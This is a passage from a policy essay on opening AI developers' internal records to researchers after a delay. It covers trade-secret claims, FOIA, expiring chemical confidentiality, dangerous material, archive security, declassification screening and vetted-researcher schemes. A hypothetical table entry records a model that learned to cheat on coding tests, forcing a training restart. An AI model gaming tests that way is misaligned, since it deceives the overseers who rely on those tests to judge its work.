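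Delayed access seems less open to the objection that disclosure laws force developers to express opinions. The developer wrote its training log and minutes for its own purposes, so a law that opened them would not make it express a new opinion. Any parts that require new writing, such as the glossary for later readers, could be limited to facts. No court appears to have ruled on a law quite like this, so the point is not settled.

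xAI's lawsuit may soon clarify the rules. It concerns AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers matters such as the sources and owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech.

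In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing what was special about its own data. He also rejected the suggestion that no consumer could use the information. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that the law would ruin a company.

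Bernal decided only that xAI had not justified emergency relief. The company can still win the case with better evidence, and its argument about notice is reasonable, because AB 2013 also covers systems that developers released before the legislature passed it.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Supporters of the law, including Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to the ingredient label on food. This comparison may help California less than they hope, because the information that the court protected in *Reilly* was also a list of ingredients.

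A training log reveals far more than a short summary of datasets, so a win for California in the Ninth Circuit would not show that the state could require access to the log. A broad win for xAI would suggest that it couldn't.

### Confidential business information under FOIA

The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. A 2019 court decision made that exemption much easier to use, so a legislature should not borrow its definition of a secret from the Act.

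The case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The department refused to release the figures. For decades, courts had asked in such cases whether disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm", and the lower courts found that releasing these figures would not.

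The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to show that competitors could use it. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

To keep the launch minutes secret under the old test, the company would have had to explain how a competitor could use the product chief's refusal to wait. Courts had held that embarrassment alone was not enough. Under the new test, if an agency had the minutes, the company would mostly have to show that they were commercial and that it had kept them private, as companies do with almost all minutes.

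Congress had already softened the effect a little. Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), which concerned a drug company's data, a federal appeals court in New York held that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. But the company met that standard, and other courts might apply it differently.

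A delayed-access law should therefore state its own test of specific competitive harm and give companies advance notice that researchers will later have access to their records. Under the Justice Department's guidance to agencies after *Argus Leader*, a company normally cannot expect confidentiality if the government indicated, when the company submitted the information, that it would publish it. Notice similarly matters in *Monsanto* because it affects whether a company can reasonably expect confidentiality.

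### Secrecy that expires

The closest existing model is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals. Companies that send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about a chemical can claim parts of it as confidential business information. Since an amendment on 22 June 2016, most of these claims expire after ten years unless the company requests an extension and EPA approves it for up to another ten years.

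By default, protection ends when a confidentiality claim expires. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before that date, and the company must apply for an extension at least 30 days before it. If the company doesn't apply, EPA no longer has to protect the information and may publish it without further notice. According to *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), EPA's slides for companies, the agency must review every extension request but can check just a sample of most new claims. If EPA refuses a request, it must give written reasons 30 days before it discloses anything.

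The first TSCA confidentiality claims reached their ten-year limit in summer 2026. On 23 April, EPA published a list of 293 claims that would expire between 22 June and 31 July, according to the National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon?* (2026). At that rate, about 2,700 would expire each year. EPA built an online form for requesting extensions, ran a webinar in May and began adding new lists every month. Law firms advised companies to compare the lists with their own files and to check that EPA had their current contact details, because some companies had merged or lost their passwords since 2016.

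Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that confidentiality claims had begun to expire by the end of June. Nobody seems to have published how many companies asked for extensions, how many EPA refused, or how much information it has released. Those figures will be the first real evidence on whether companies give up old secrets when keeping them takes some effort.

EPA's rules offer some lessons for an AI law. Confidentiality claims for a chemical's identity share a single expiry date, which depends on the first approved claim that any company made after the 2016 amendment, and a later filing by another company does not extend it. An AI law needs the same rule, or a developer could keep a training method secret indefinitely by claiming it again for each new model that uses it. Companies also cannot add claims at renewal or revive those that EPA has rejected.

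The rule's exemptions, however, would be dangerous to copy. EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* page lists several kinds of information for which confidentiality claims never expire, including manufacturing processes, the full composition of mixtures with percentages, and the names of suppliers. The equivalents for an AI model would be its training methods, its data mix and the companies that sold data to its developer. Under the same exemptions, a developer could keep nearly everything of interest in the training log secret permanently.

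The test for renewal may also be fairly lenient. For information other than a chemical's identity, a company can rely on the reasons it gave in its original filing. A reason that was good in 2016 may no longer be good in 2026, and the main purpose of an expiry date should be to make the company give a new explanation.

If EPA is late in sending its warning or finishing a review, the law also protects companies by keeping the information closed until it does. Beveridge & Diamond report that EPA is falling further behind its legal deadlines in general, and had a backlog of 571 notices and applications for new chemicals and uses on 1 June. Its power to collect fees from chemical companies was due to lapse at the end of September unless Congress renewed it. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) puts the number of affected submissions at several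 thousand by the end of 2027, so an understaffed agency could easily make expiring claims permanent again.

Disputed secrets can also be shared under restrictions. In a lawsuit over the same law, a federal court in December 2025 required EPA to give environmental groups 84 complete notices about new chemicals, under an order limiting what the groups can do with them. *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*, an article by industry lawyers on Mondaq, criticizes the companies' exclusion from negotiations over those limits. The procedural criticism is fair, and an AI developer should have a chance to object before outsiders read its claimed secrets, even if it then loses.

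### Testing a claim on the training log

Under the delays suggested earlier, the settings and engineers' fixes in the March 2026 training log would open to approved researchers in March 2028 and to other scholars in March 2030. Suppose that these dates are legally binding, and that the developer wants to keep parts of the log closed after 2030. It would have to make a claim, in five steps:

1. **Itemised list.** By September 2029 the developer lists each passage it wants to keep closed, with a public description that does not give the secret away. It cannot claim the whole log, and anything it leaves off the list opens on time.
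2. **Stated harm.** For each passage, the developer explains what a competitor could do with the information and roughly what this would save. It confirms that it still keeps the information secret and has checked whether anyone has published it. It must give current reasons and cannot reuse those from 2026.
3. **Expiry date.** Each claim ends after two years at most, or earlier if the developer stops using the method. The developer can renew it, but has to make the case again.
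4. **Inspection.** A neutral reviewer who works for the review board, understands how companies train models and has no stake in any developer reads the passages in full. The reviewer rules within 60 days, and the developer can appeal to a court before anything opens, because nobody can make a published secret secret again.
5. **Penalty.** A senior employee signs the claim, and the company pays a fine if it knowingly included a false statement.

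The requirement for detail follows Judge Bernal's complaint about xAI. A company probably has a real secret if it can explain exactly how a rival would use a passage, but it may not if it can only say that its data is important.

The table shows how a reviewer might rule on five entries in the log.

| Entry in the training log | Harm the developer states | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule for adjusting the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) | A rival could copy it and save several trial runs | Open, because other researchers published a very similar schedule in 2028 |
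| The exact shares of code, web pages and books in the data | A rival could match the mix without paying for the experiments | Closed until March 2032, with rough shares published now |
| A fix that stopped the run from becoming unstable | A rival could avoid losing weeks of computing time | Closed while the developer still uses it, until March 2032 at the latest |
| A restart after the model learned to cheat on coding tests | A rival would learn which settings to avoid | The date and the behaviour open; the settings stay closed until March 2031 |
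| An engineer's note that managers skipped a safety check to save four days | The note would damage the company's reputation | Open, because no competitor could use it |

The restart is the most important entry for a safety researcher, and the reviewer can disclose most of it because what the model did is separate from the settings that caused it. Sometimes the two will be inseparable, and the law would then have to specify which interest takes priority. Hattingh's public-interest rule is a sensible way to do so. If the rule requires disclosure, the government should be prepared to pay whatever the secret is still worth.

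The engineer's note would be easy to rule on only if the law clearly excluded embarrassment as a reason for secrecy or left safety decisions out of its definition of a trade secret. The McKinsey judgment, for example, left opioid sales strategies out of its definition.

Slow review of a trade secret claim should not keep the log closed for years, as can happen with claims about chemicals. But opening a passage automatically when the reviewer misses a deadline would punish the developer for the reviewer's delay, and the developer might seek compensation. A reasonable compromise is to let approved researchers keep their access under a duty of confidentiality while the claim is pending, and to have everyone else wait. The board should publish the number of overdue claims so that a legislature can see when the board needs more staff.

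The size of the fine depends on how often reviewers catch false claims. Let G be what a company gains from a false claim that nobody detects, p the chance of detection, and F the fine. A false claim pays on average if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × F, so to deter it the fine must be larger than

G × (1 − p)/p.

If the reviewer checks one claim in five and catches every false one among them, p is 0.2 and the fine must be more than four times the gain. If the reviewer checks every claim and catches four false ones in five, a fine of just over a quarter of the gain is enough. For a false claim worth $10 million to a developer, the fine would have to exceed $40 million in the first case and $2.5 million in the second. Both are well above the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53.

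A company should be fined for a false trade-secret claim only if it knew the claim was false. If a developer honestly overestimates the value of an old training trick, its claim should fail and researchers should be able to read the withheld passage, but it should not be fined. If honest mistakes were fined, companies would spend more on lawyers to defend each claim, and small developers might give up secrets they had a right to keep.

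## Withholding material that stays dangerous

A trade-secret claim should fail once competitors can no longer gain from the passage, but some passages would still be dangerous. The launch file's note on the software flaw could help a thief who has no interest in building AI models. A safety test on biology might contain instructions that nobody should ever publish. A delayed-access law needs separate rules for such material, and they need to be narrow because a company could describe almost any awkward record as a security risk.

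### What could end the danger

| Material | What someone could do with it | What could end the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without its safeguards | Anyone can already download an equally capable model |
| Algorithmic secrets | Train a powerful model more cheaply, perhaps in secret | Others publish the method, or better methods replace it |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Break into computers | Most users have installed a fix or stopped using the software |
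| Biological or chemical details | Injure or kill many people | Possibly nothing, though a reliable defence might |
| Security arrangements | Get past guards, locks or network defences | The company has replaced them and no longer uses anything similar |
| Classified work | Depends on the subject | The government declassifies it |

An archive of records should never hold model weights, which are the easiest material to rule out. A historian cannot read them, and a researcher who wants to repeat an old test can run the model on the developer's computers without a copy.

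Algorithmic secrets are much harder to separate from other records. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that such secrets exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a short conversation can give one away. Removing one file from the launch records would not protect a training method if engineers had also discussed it in forty messages.

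The RAND study describes five levels of protection, depending on who might try to steal the secret. Protection against the most capable governments could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on staff travel and communication. A method that needs this much protection should stay with the developer rather than go to an archive. But a developer will find it hard to argue that a method needs this protection if it lets its engineers discuss the method over ordinary chat software.

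Material does not always become less dangerous with age. The US Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) warns that old nuclear weapon designs are valuable to newcomers because they are often simpler to build. The comparison applies better to biological details than to AI training methods, because newer training methods usually need less computing power than old ones.

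A developer can't declassify work, so a researcher would have to wait for the government to do it. The law should limit this exception to the classified passages. Otherwise, a company could withhold the minutes of its launch meetings by attaching a classified test result to them.

For the other categories, the review board could give each withheld passage a review date and name an event that would allow its release. It might check every year whether users had installed a software fix, and every five years whether a biological detail was still dangerous. If the developer could no longer explain the danger, the board would release the passage to researchers.

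### Harmless records that add up

Individually harmless records can reveal a secret when someone reads them together. The Department of Energy called this "mosaic and compilation".

Suppose a reviewer removes the name of the server software from the launch file's note. In a message from the same week, an employee complains about a late call with the software's maker and mentions the time difference. An expense claim lists the city an engineer flew to afterwards. Neither record is dangerous alone, but together with a public list of software companies they might be enough to identify the product.

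AI makes such combinations easier to find. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* (2026) describes how AI can find relevant files in a huge archive that a keyword search would miss. A thief would benefit from this ability as much as a historian would.

Reviewers cannot check every combination of records, because 10,000 records contain almost 50 million pairs and far more groups of three. It would be more practical for one reviewer to handle all the records about a particular hazard and keep a list of what is already public. The reviewer could also ask an AI model to try to work out the missing name from the planned release.

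The mosaic argument, that a page harmless on its own could be dangerous when combined with other material, is easy to abuse because it could be made about any page. A developer that relies on it should have to show the reviewer the other material and explain what the combination would reveal. If the developer cannot do this, researchers should get access to the page.

### One archive as a target

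A central archive would be another target for spies and other thieves, and one successful theft from it could expose several companies. AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that US AI companies are already vulnerable to hackers and insiders who want models, algorithmic secrets and training data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the main defence for algorithmic secrets. This means splitting information up so that few people and computers hold all of it, whereas a central archive gathers it in one place.

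To estimate roughly the effect of splitting the archive, suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of breaking into any given store. If a single store holds five developers' records, the chance that thieves get all of them within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With five separate stores, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, but each break-in exposes only one developer's records. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the chance of losing all five collections falls to about 1 in 125,000 if the break-ins are independent.

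Security breaches at separate archives might not be independent, since five archives could use the same faulty software. Five small archives might also each have worse security than one large one, but a thief would have less reason to attack any of them. Separate archives with a shared public catalogue seem the better choice, with the most dangerous passages left out of all of them.

### The AI 2040 plan

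The AI 2040 transparency plan, cited earlier as an argument against waiting, is part of a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The scenario calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres to check that both keep to their agreement.

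Under the plan, companies would do their research in special data centres with three databases. An "opaque" internal database would hold the model weights, some datasets and some training settings, and nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could look inside it. A "transparent" internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the transparent database, and whatever left the data centre would go into a public database.

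The plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to protect the weights, and would use an auction to decide who could use the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so sending it out would take 23 days even if a thief had the whole connection. All the transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation, roughly 8 gigabytes of text under the earlier assumption about their length, would take just over two hours. A training method might take less than a second. The limit is therefore a good defence for weights but almost useless for algorithmic secrets, as acknowledged in the plan.

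They made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under three regimes.

| Regime | What may leave the research site | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, immediately | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports by auditors, the researchers themselves, and weights sent to the data centres that serve customers | About 47% |
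| Algorithmic security | Only weights sent to those data centres; researchers and auditors stay on site | About 14% |

The authors say they are not security experts and would like forecasts that specify how quickly the leaks happen. That timing matters a lot for delayed access, because without it a method that leaks after four years counts the same as one that leaks after a month.

The authors expect 47% of all progress to leak even when reviewers redact every report, mainly because researchers go home knowing the methods. If that estimate is roughly right, closing old records protects methods less than a developer might claim, since departing staff will already have taken many of them elsewhere.

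### Openness and faster rivals

The plan recommends the leakiest regime because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret AI projects. The regime is meant to let outside experts find mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe. Another reason it gives is that anyone intending to break the US–China agreement would find it harder to fool the whole public than a few overworked auditors.

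*Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR evaluator for Planned Obsolescence, describes the evaluator's experience of working with restricted access. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, the evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, and they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the companies' answers. When colleagues outside the group saw the answers, they raised many points that the group had missed.

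But the same essay concedes that full transparency would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up a large part of the US lead over China. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) also object that new methods might give dangerous capabilities to models whose weights are already public, and that a government could not take back a method it regretted publishing.

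The agreement proposed in Plan A is intended to slow the discovery of new methods, so there would be less to leak. It is also intended to limit a secret project to about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a roughly 10% chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

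The second number is a serious problem for the plan. If the deal collapsed, published methods would stay public and nothing would limit how rivals used them. No such deal exists today, so the objection about rivals is stronger now than in the scenario. A delay gives up some of the benefits of openness, but it lets a legislature change the rules for records that have not yet opened.

### A warning from nuclear records

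Some of the files that US agencies opened under the 1995 automatic declassification programme still contained nuclear secrets. In October 1998 Congress required agencies to check old records page by page unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain such secrets. Congress extended the rule a year later, and the two provisions are known as the Kyl-Lott amendment.

The Department of Energy's 1999 report covered releases from before the amendment. The department had audited about 948,000 pages in files that were already open, and found nuclear secrets in documents totaling about 14,890 pages. Some documents described weapon designs, and others gave the power of particular weapons or the places where the military had kept them. The department had compelling evidence that a researcher had obtained and used a secret in only one case, which concerned weapons stationed in a foreign country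 in the early 1950s. Foreign spies could also have used the files, but they would have been unlikely to cite them in published work.

By 2006 the department had reviewed 204 million pages, at a cost of nearly $22 million, and withdrawn 6,640 of them, or about one in 31,000 (Aftergood, 2006, *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*). The 1999 figure is larger, probably because it counts every page of the affected documents. The review cost about 11 cents per page checked, or about $3,300 per page withdrawn.

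That cost might be justified for a page that helps someone build a bomb, but most of the withdrawn pages concerned the numbers and locations of old weapons, as *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) explains. Reviewers of other documents even blacked out the fact that the United States once had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which defence secretaries had published in the 1960s and 1970s.

One batch of more than 2.5 million pages contained nine secret pages about technology from the 1940s and 1950s. To secure them, the Department of Energy withdrew seven reels of microfilm that also held 2,100 harmless pages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, criticised the programme for "absolute risk avoidance" in *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified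 Info Drop Sharply* (2006).

The main harm to historians was delay. The Navy's history office closed nearly all its records from the 1960s onwards pending review, and in 2009 it told two historians that a review might start in 2012. They had asked it to check particular files on request, as the National Archives had done during its own review, but it refused (FAS, *Barriers to Archival Access Stymie Historical Research*). The amendment also slowed work on a backlog of 400 million pages that President Obama wanted cleared by the end of 2013. Two years before the deadline, archivists had finished only 26.6 million pages, according to FAS's *Agencies are Likely to Miss 2013 Declassification Deadline*. The National Security Archive's *Recent Nuclear Declassifications and Denials* (2023) reports that some documents that had once been open were not reopened for 20 years.

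The rules gave officials good reason to be this cautious. The *Kyl Lott Amendments* required the Energy Secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of each accidental release, but apparently nobody had to report harmless pages that were withheld. A law on AI records should make the review board publish both kinds of mistake and should set an end date for any rule that requires a second review of everything. The nuclear rule has no end date, and the current U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* shows that Congress re-enacted it in December 2025.

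### Screening by people and by AI

People cannot read everything that a large organisation now writes. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the US State Department's declassification reviews, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the department's reviewers could handle about eight million pages a year. The Obama presidential library alone holds 250 terabytes of digital records, or about 1.6 billion pages at Charlston's conversion rate. Reviewing all of it would take the department 200 years.

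In October 2022 the US State Department began testing software on diplomatic cables, the formal messages between embassies and Washington. It trained a model on people's decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model scored each new cable from 0 to 1, and a high score meant the cable should probably stay closed. People reviewed the cables with scores in the uncertain range.

The department then compared the model's decisions on cables from 1997 with decisions its reviewers had already made. The model was right 99.29% of the time when it decided to open a cable, but only 81.43% of the time when it decided to keep one closed. The department wanted the model to err toward keeping cables closed, and people checked every decision to keep one closed.

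For the 1998 cables, reviewers first read a sample so that the department could retrain the model on new topics and current worries. The model then sorted all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes:

| Decision | Cables | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 72,891 | 60% |
| Keep closed | 1,427 | 1% |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 39% |

Part of the model's accuracy came from leaving the hardest cables to people. Even so, if 0.71% of its decisions to open were wrong, it would have wrongly cleared about 520 of the cables from 1998 before anyone checked. "Wrong" here means the model disagreed with human reviewers, who make mistakes too.

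By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department still uses people to check the model's work, read the cables where its result is uncertain, and notice when the topics change.

These results are better than those of an earlier study of nearly a million cables from the 1970s, in which algorithms found 90% of the classified cables and wrongly flagged just under 11% of the others (quoted in Schneier, *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets*). The two tests measured different things, though, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

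AI developers' records would be harder to screen than cables. Cables have a standard format, and the department had years of earlier decisions to learn from. A launch file mixes code, chat messages and agent transcripts, and nobody has yet made thousands of decisions about which of these records are dangerous. Scientific American reports that researchers who want to train AI to review emails still lack public examples, so they often use the Enron collection. Today's language models can follow written instructions and need fewer examples, but somebody would still have to measure how often they fail.

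### Ten million pages

An invented case shows why even a very accurate screen leaves a lot of work. A developer has N = 10 million pages of old records, of which d = 1,000 are dangerous. The screen catches s = 99% of the dangerous pages and wrongly flags f = 2% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pages | 990 | 10 |
| Safe pages | 199,980 | 9,799,020 |

The screen misses 10 dangerous pages and holds back about 200,000 safe ones. The share of flagged pages that are really dangerous is

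s × d / (s × d + f × (N − d)) = 990/200,970 ≈ 0.5%,

or about one in 203. The share is so low because dangerous pages are rare, and 2% of a huge number is still a large number.

If the developer simply withheld everything the screen flagged, scholars would lose 200,000 harmless pages. People should therefore read the flagged pages. This would cost about $70,000 to $150,000 at the UCSF library's 2021 prices for screening and redaction, compared with $3.5 million to $7.5 million for reading all 10 million pages. Experts in biology or computer security would charge more. A tired reader may also miss a dangerous page after seeing 202 harmless ones in a row.

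The 10 missed pages are harder to deal with. A second screen with the same error rates would cut the average number of misses from 10 to 0.1 if the two screens made unrelated mistakes and the developer held back every page that either one flagged. But this would nearly double the number of safe pages held back, to about 396,000. The two screens would also probably make related mistakes, since both might miss a dangerous passage in unusual slang.

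Spot checks of the released pages would hardly help, because a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 10. To measure how much a screen misses, the board could secretly add realistic test pages and count how many get through.

Whether 10 misses are acceptable depends on what the missed pages contain. Ten descriptions of a door lock that the company has since replaced would do no harm, but one page of biological instructions might do a great deal. So experts in those fields should read every page from biological and chemical tests before release, while the screen can handle most ordinary messages. A missed page would also do less harm while only researchers in a secure reading room could see it.

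### Releasing part of a record

A record that contains a dangerous passage is seldom dangerous throughout. The launch file's note on the software flaw names the product and the faulty part and gives the steps for exploiting the flaw. A researcher studying the launch decision needs none of these details, but would want to know when the developer learned of the flaw, whom it told and whether knowing about it affected the launch.

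The review board could therefore release a summary such as this one on the same date as the minutes:

> In February the model found an unknown flaw in server software that many companies use. An attacker could have used it to take control of a machine. The developer told the software's maker nine days later. No one discussed the flaw at the launch meeting in March.

The last two sentences would probably interest a historian more than anything else in the note. The full note could follow once most users had the fix, except for any technique that still worked on other software. If the maker never fixed the flaw, the summary would stay public and the board would explain each year why the rest was still closed.

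Computer security has a similar custom for new flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how researchers usually tell a product's maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The paper also points out that a hidden flaw is still there for someone else to find. A developer that wants to withhold a note about such a flaw should therefore have to prove that it told the maker. Otherwise secrecy would protect the developer and leave the software's users exposed.

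Partial release would work for the other categories too. For a biological test, researchers could see the score, the company's danger threshold and the decision that followed, but not the model's answers. From a security file, they could learn that managers postponed an upgrade for eight months, but they would not see a plan of the building.

A summary can mislead, especially if the developer writes it. For example, a company might replace "nine days later" with "promptly". The hashes described earlier can prove that the original record has not changed, but not that a summary of it is fair. Someone from the review board should compare each summary with the full record and sign the summary, and researchers should be able to make the same comparison once the danger has passed.

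## Admitting researchers and checking what they publish

Under the delays suggested earlier, launch minutes would open to approved researchers after one year and to other scholars after three. Somebody has to decide which researchers to approve and what they may take out of the secure reading room. The developer should not make either decision alone, because the researchers will be studying its conduct.

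The social media company X shows what can happen when a company vets researchers itself. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers who want public data from a very large platform apply directly to the platform. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker to which researchers send their correspondence with platforms. X gave none of the tracked applicants direct access. It rejected some outright and sent others repeated rounds of questions. Researchers with a grievance may be more likely to submit their correspondence, so X's full record could be somewhat better. But in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making this access unduly difficult, and in July 2026 X promised to rebuild its vetting.

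### Independence by permission

A company can also choose good researchers, treat them well and still limit what they find. In 2020 Meta let a group of outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. In one experiment, thousands of users who had agreed to take part saw posts in chronological order for three months, instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. This changed what they saw but had no measurable effect on their political polarization. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

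The academics had strong protections. They took no pay from Meta, registered their methods before they saw results, and had the final say over the text of the papers. But Meta's employees ran the analyses, because only they could work with the raw data.

The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. One problem was that the academics could ask only for data they knew about, and Meta's staff knew far more about what existed.

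In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out in *Science* that Meta had reduced misinformation in its usual news feed by making emergency changes around the election. The experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with an unusual version of the normal one. A dated log of changes to the feed would have helped outsiders notice this sooner. A historian of AI launches would similarly need a catalogue of records that someone other than the developer has checked.

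### The census research centres

US census research centres are probably the best working model of a secure reading room. They let approved scholars use confidential federal data about households and companies. Applicants give fingerprints and undergo a background investigation, and approval usually takes 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

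Successful applicants receive "special sworn status", which makes them liable to the same penalties as Census Bureau employees. They must keep confidential information secret for life, and anyone who discloses it faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *Researcher Handbook* (2026) describes how researchers work at the centers. They use terminals without hard drives, connected to the bureau's servers but not to the internet. They cannot bring in a laptop or take out handwritten notes. Outside the room, they may not discuss results the bureau has not cleared, even with colleagues on the same project.

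To publish a result, a researcher submits it with a description of the data behind it. Officials then check whether the result could reveal anything about a person or company. The handbook advises allowing at least six weeks. Officials also keep a running total of what each project has released, so nobody can avoid a stricter review by splitting a large request into small ones.

Researchers must document their programs and data well enough for others to reproduce the results. The bureau keeps each project's files on its servers for two years and then archives them on tape. If a journal's referees ask for more work after a project has ended, the researchers can apply to reopen it.

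Two features of the Census Bureau's system would be badly suited to AI records. The bureau decides who gets in, and projects that use its data must benefit the bureau's own work. These rules are tolerable there because the scholars are studying households and companies rather than the bureau. An AI developer with the same power could reject a historian whose research did not benefit it.

The census output check is also too strict for AI records. Researchers may publish only statistics about groups, and even revealing that a particular company is in the data counts as a disclosure. These rules would stop a historian of AI launches from reporting that a named developer overruled its testers five times. An output check for AI records should protect trade secrets, dangerous details and private individuals, but not hide which company a finding is about.

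### Historians and classified files

Executive Order 13526 allows agencies to let historians read classified files before the files are opened to the public. Readers normally need official clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information. An agency can waive the need-to-know requirement for historical research if a senior official states in writing that access is consistent with national security.

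The CIA's version has many more conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to Classified CIA Information by Historical Researchers* (2016), a CIA panel must make eight written findings before it can recommend a historian. For example, it must find that the project is serious and that it expects the agency can eventually release a substantial amount of the material. The historian must pass a security check and let the CIA review their notes and manuscript. Access lasts at most two years unless the agency renews it. A senior CIA official makes the final decision unless the director overrides it, and the rules provide no appeal.

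An AI law should not make applicants prove that every other way of getting the records has failed, because that condition could defeat the purpose of admitting researchers. The CIA considers historians only if they could not get what they need through freedom of information requests or declassification reviews. *Historical Researchers*, an undated internal CIA memo, discussed adopting a policy like this and predicted that it would result in "virtually all applications being denied". The memo is not evidence of how the CIA applies its present rule, but an agency that would rather not admit historians could use such a rule to reject nearly all of them.

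The National Science Foundation has a better rule for checking manuscripts. *Access by historical researchers and former Presidential appointees*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the agency to review a historian's notes and drafts "solely for the purpose of determining that no classified information is disclosed". The rule gives reviewers no grounds to object to the historian's conclusions.

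### Europe's regulators as gatekeepers

Article 40 of the DSA lets a national regulator, rather than the company, decide which researchers get unpublished data. The regulator can order a very large platform or search engine to give the data to researchers it has vetted. The researchers must work for a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the outcome, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They may study only "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public security or children.

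The company cannot simply refuse the order. Within 15 days of receiving it, the company may ask the regulator to change it on one of two grounds: that the company does not have the data, or that access would create a significant weakness in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must also propose another way to meet the request. For example, if a researcher asked for a ranking algorithm, it might offer a reading room or a set of test results instead. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. An AI law could copy this procedure almost unchanged.

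The first results are much less encouraging. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague the same day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) recount in *If at first you don't succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected them on 19 February for failing five of the seven criteria.

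The three applicants all worked at Dutch universities, but they had not proved that they were university researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. The regulator also wanted more information about their independence, data security, choice of data and publication plans. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, though this would be difficult for a historian at a small college.

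By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that the research group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google. Later that month, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a conference talk that regulators had yet to approve any application. These accounts conflict, but even if the first is correct, it documents only one approval in the scheme's first eleven months.

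The Irish regulator decides most cases, wherever the researcher applies, because many of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland. This workload is part of the trouble, and a single review board for AI records would face the same problem if it had too few staff. The board should at least tell applicants about simple defects, such as a missing translation, and let them correct these before it decides.

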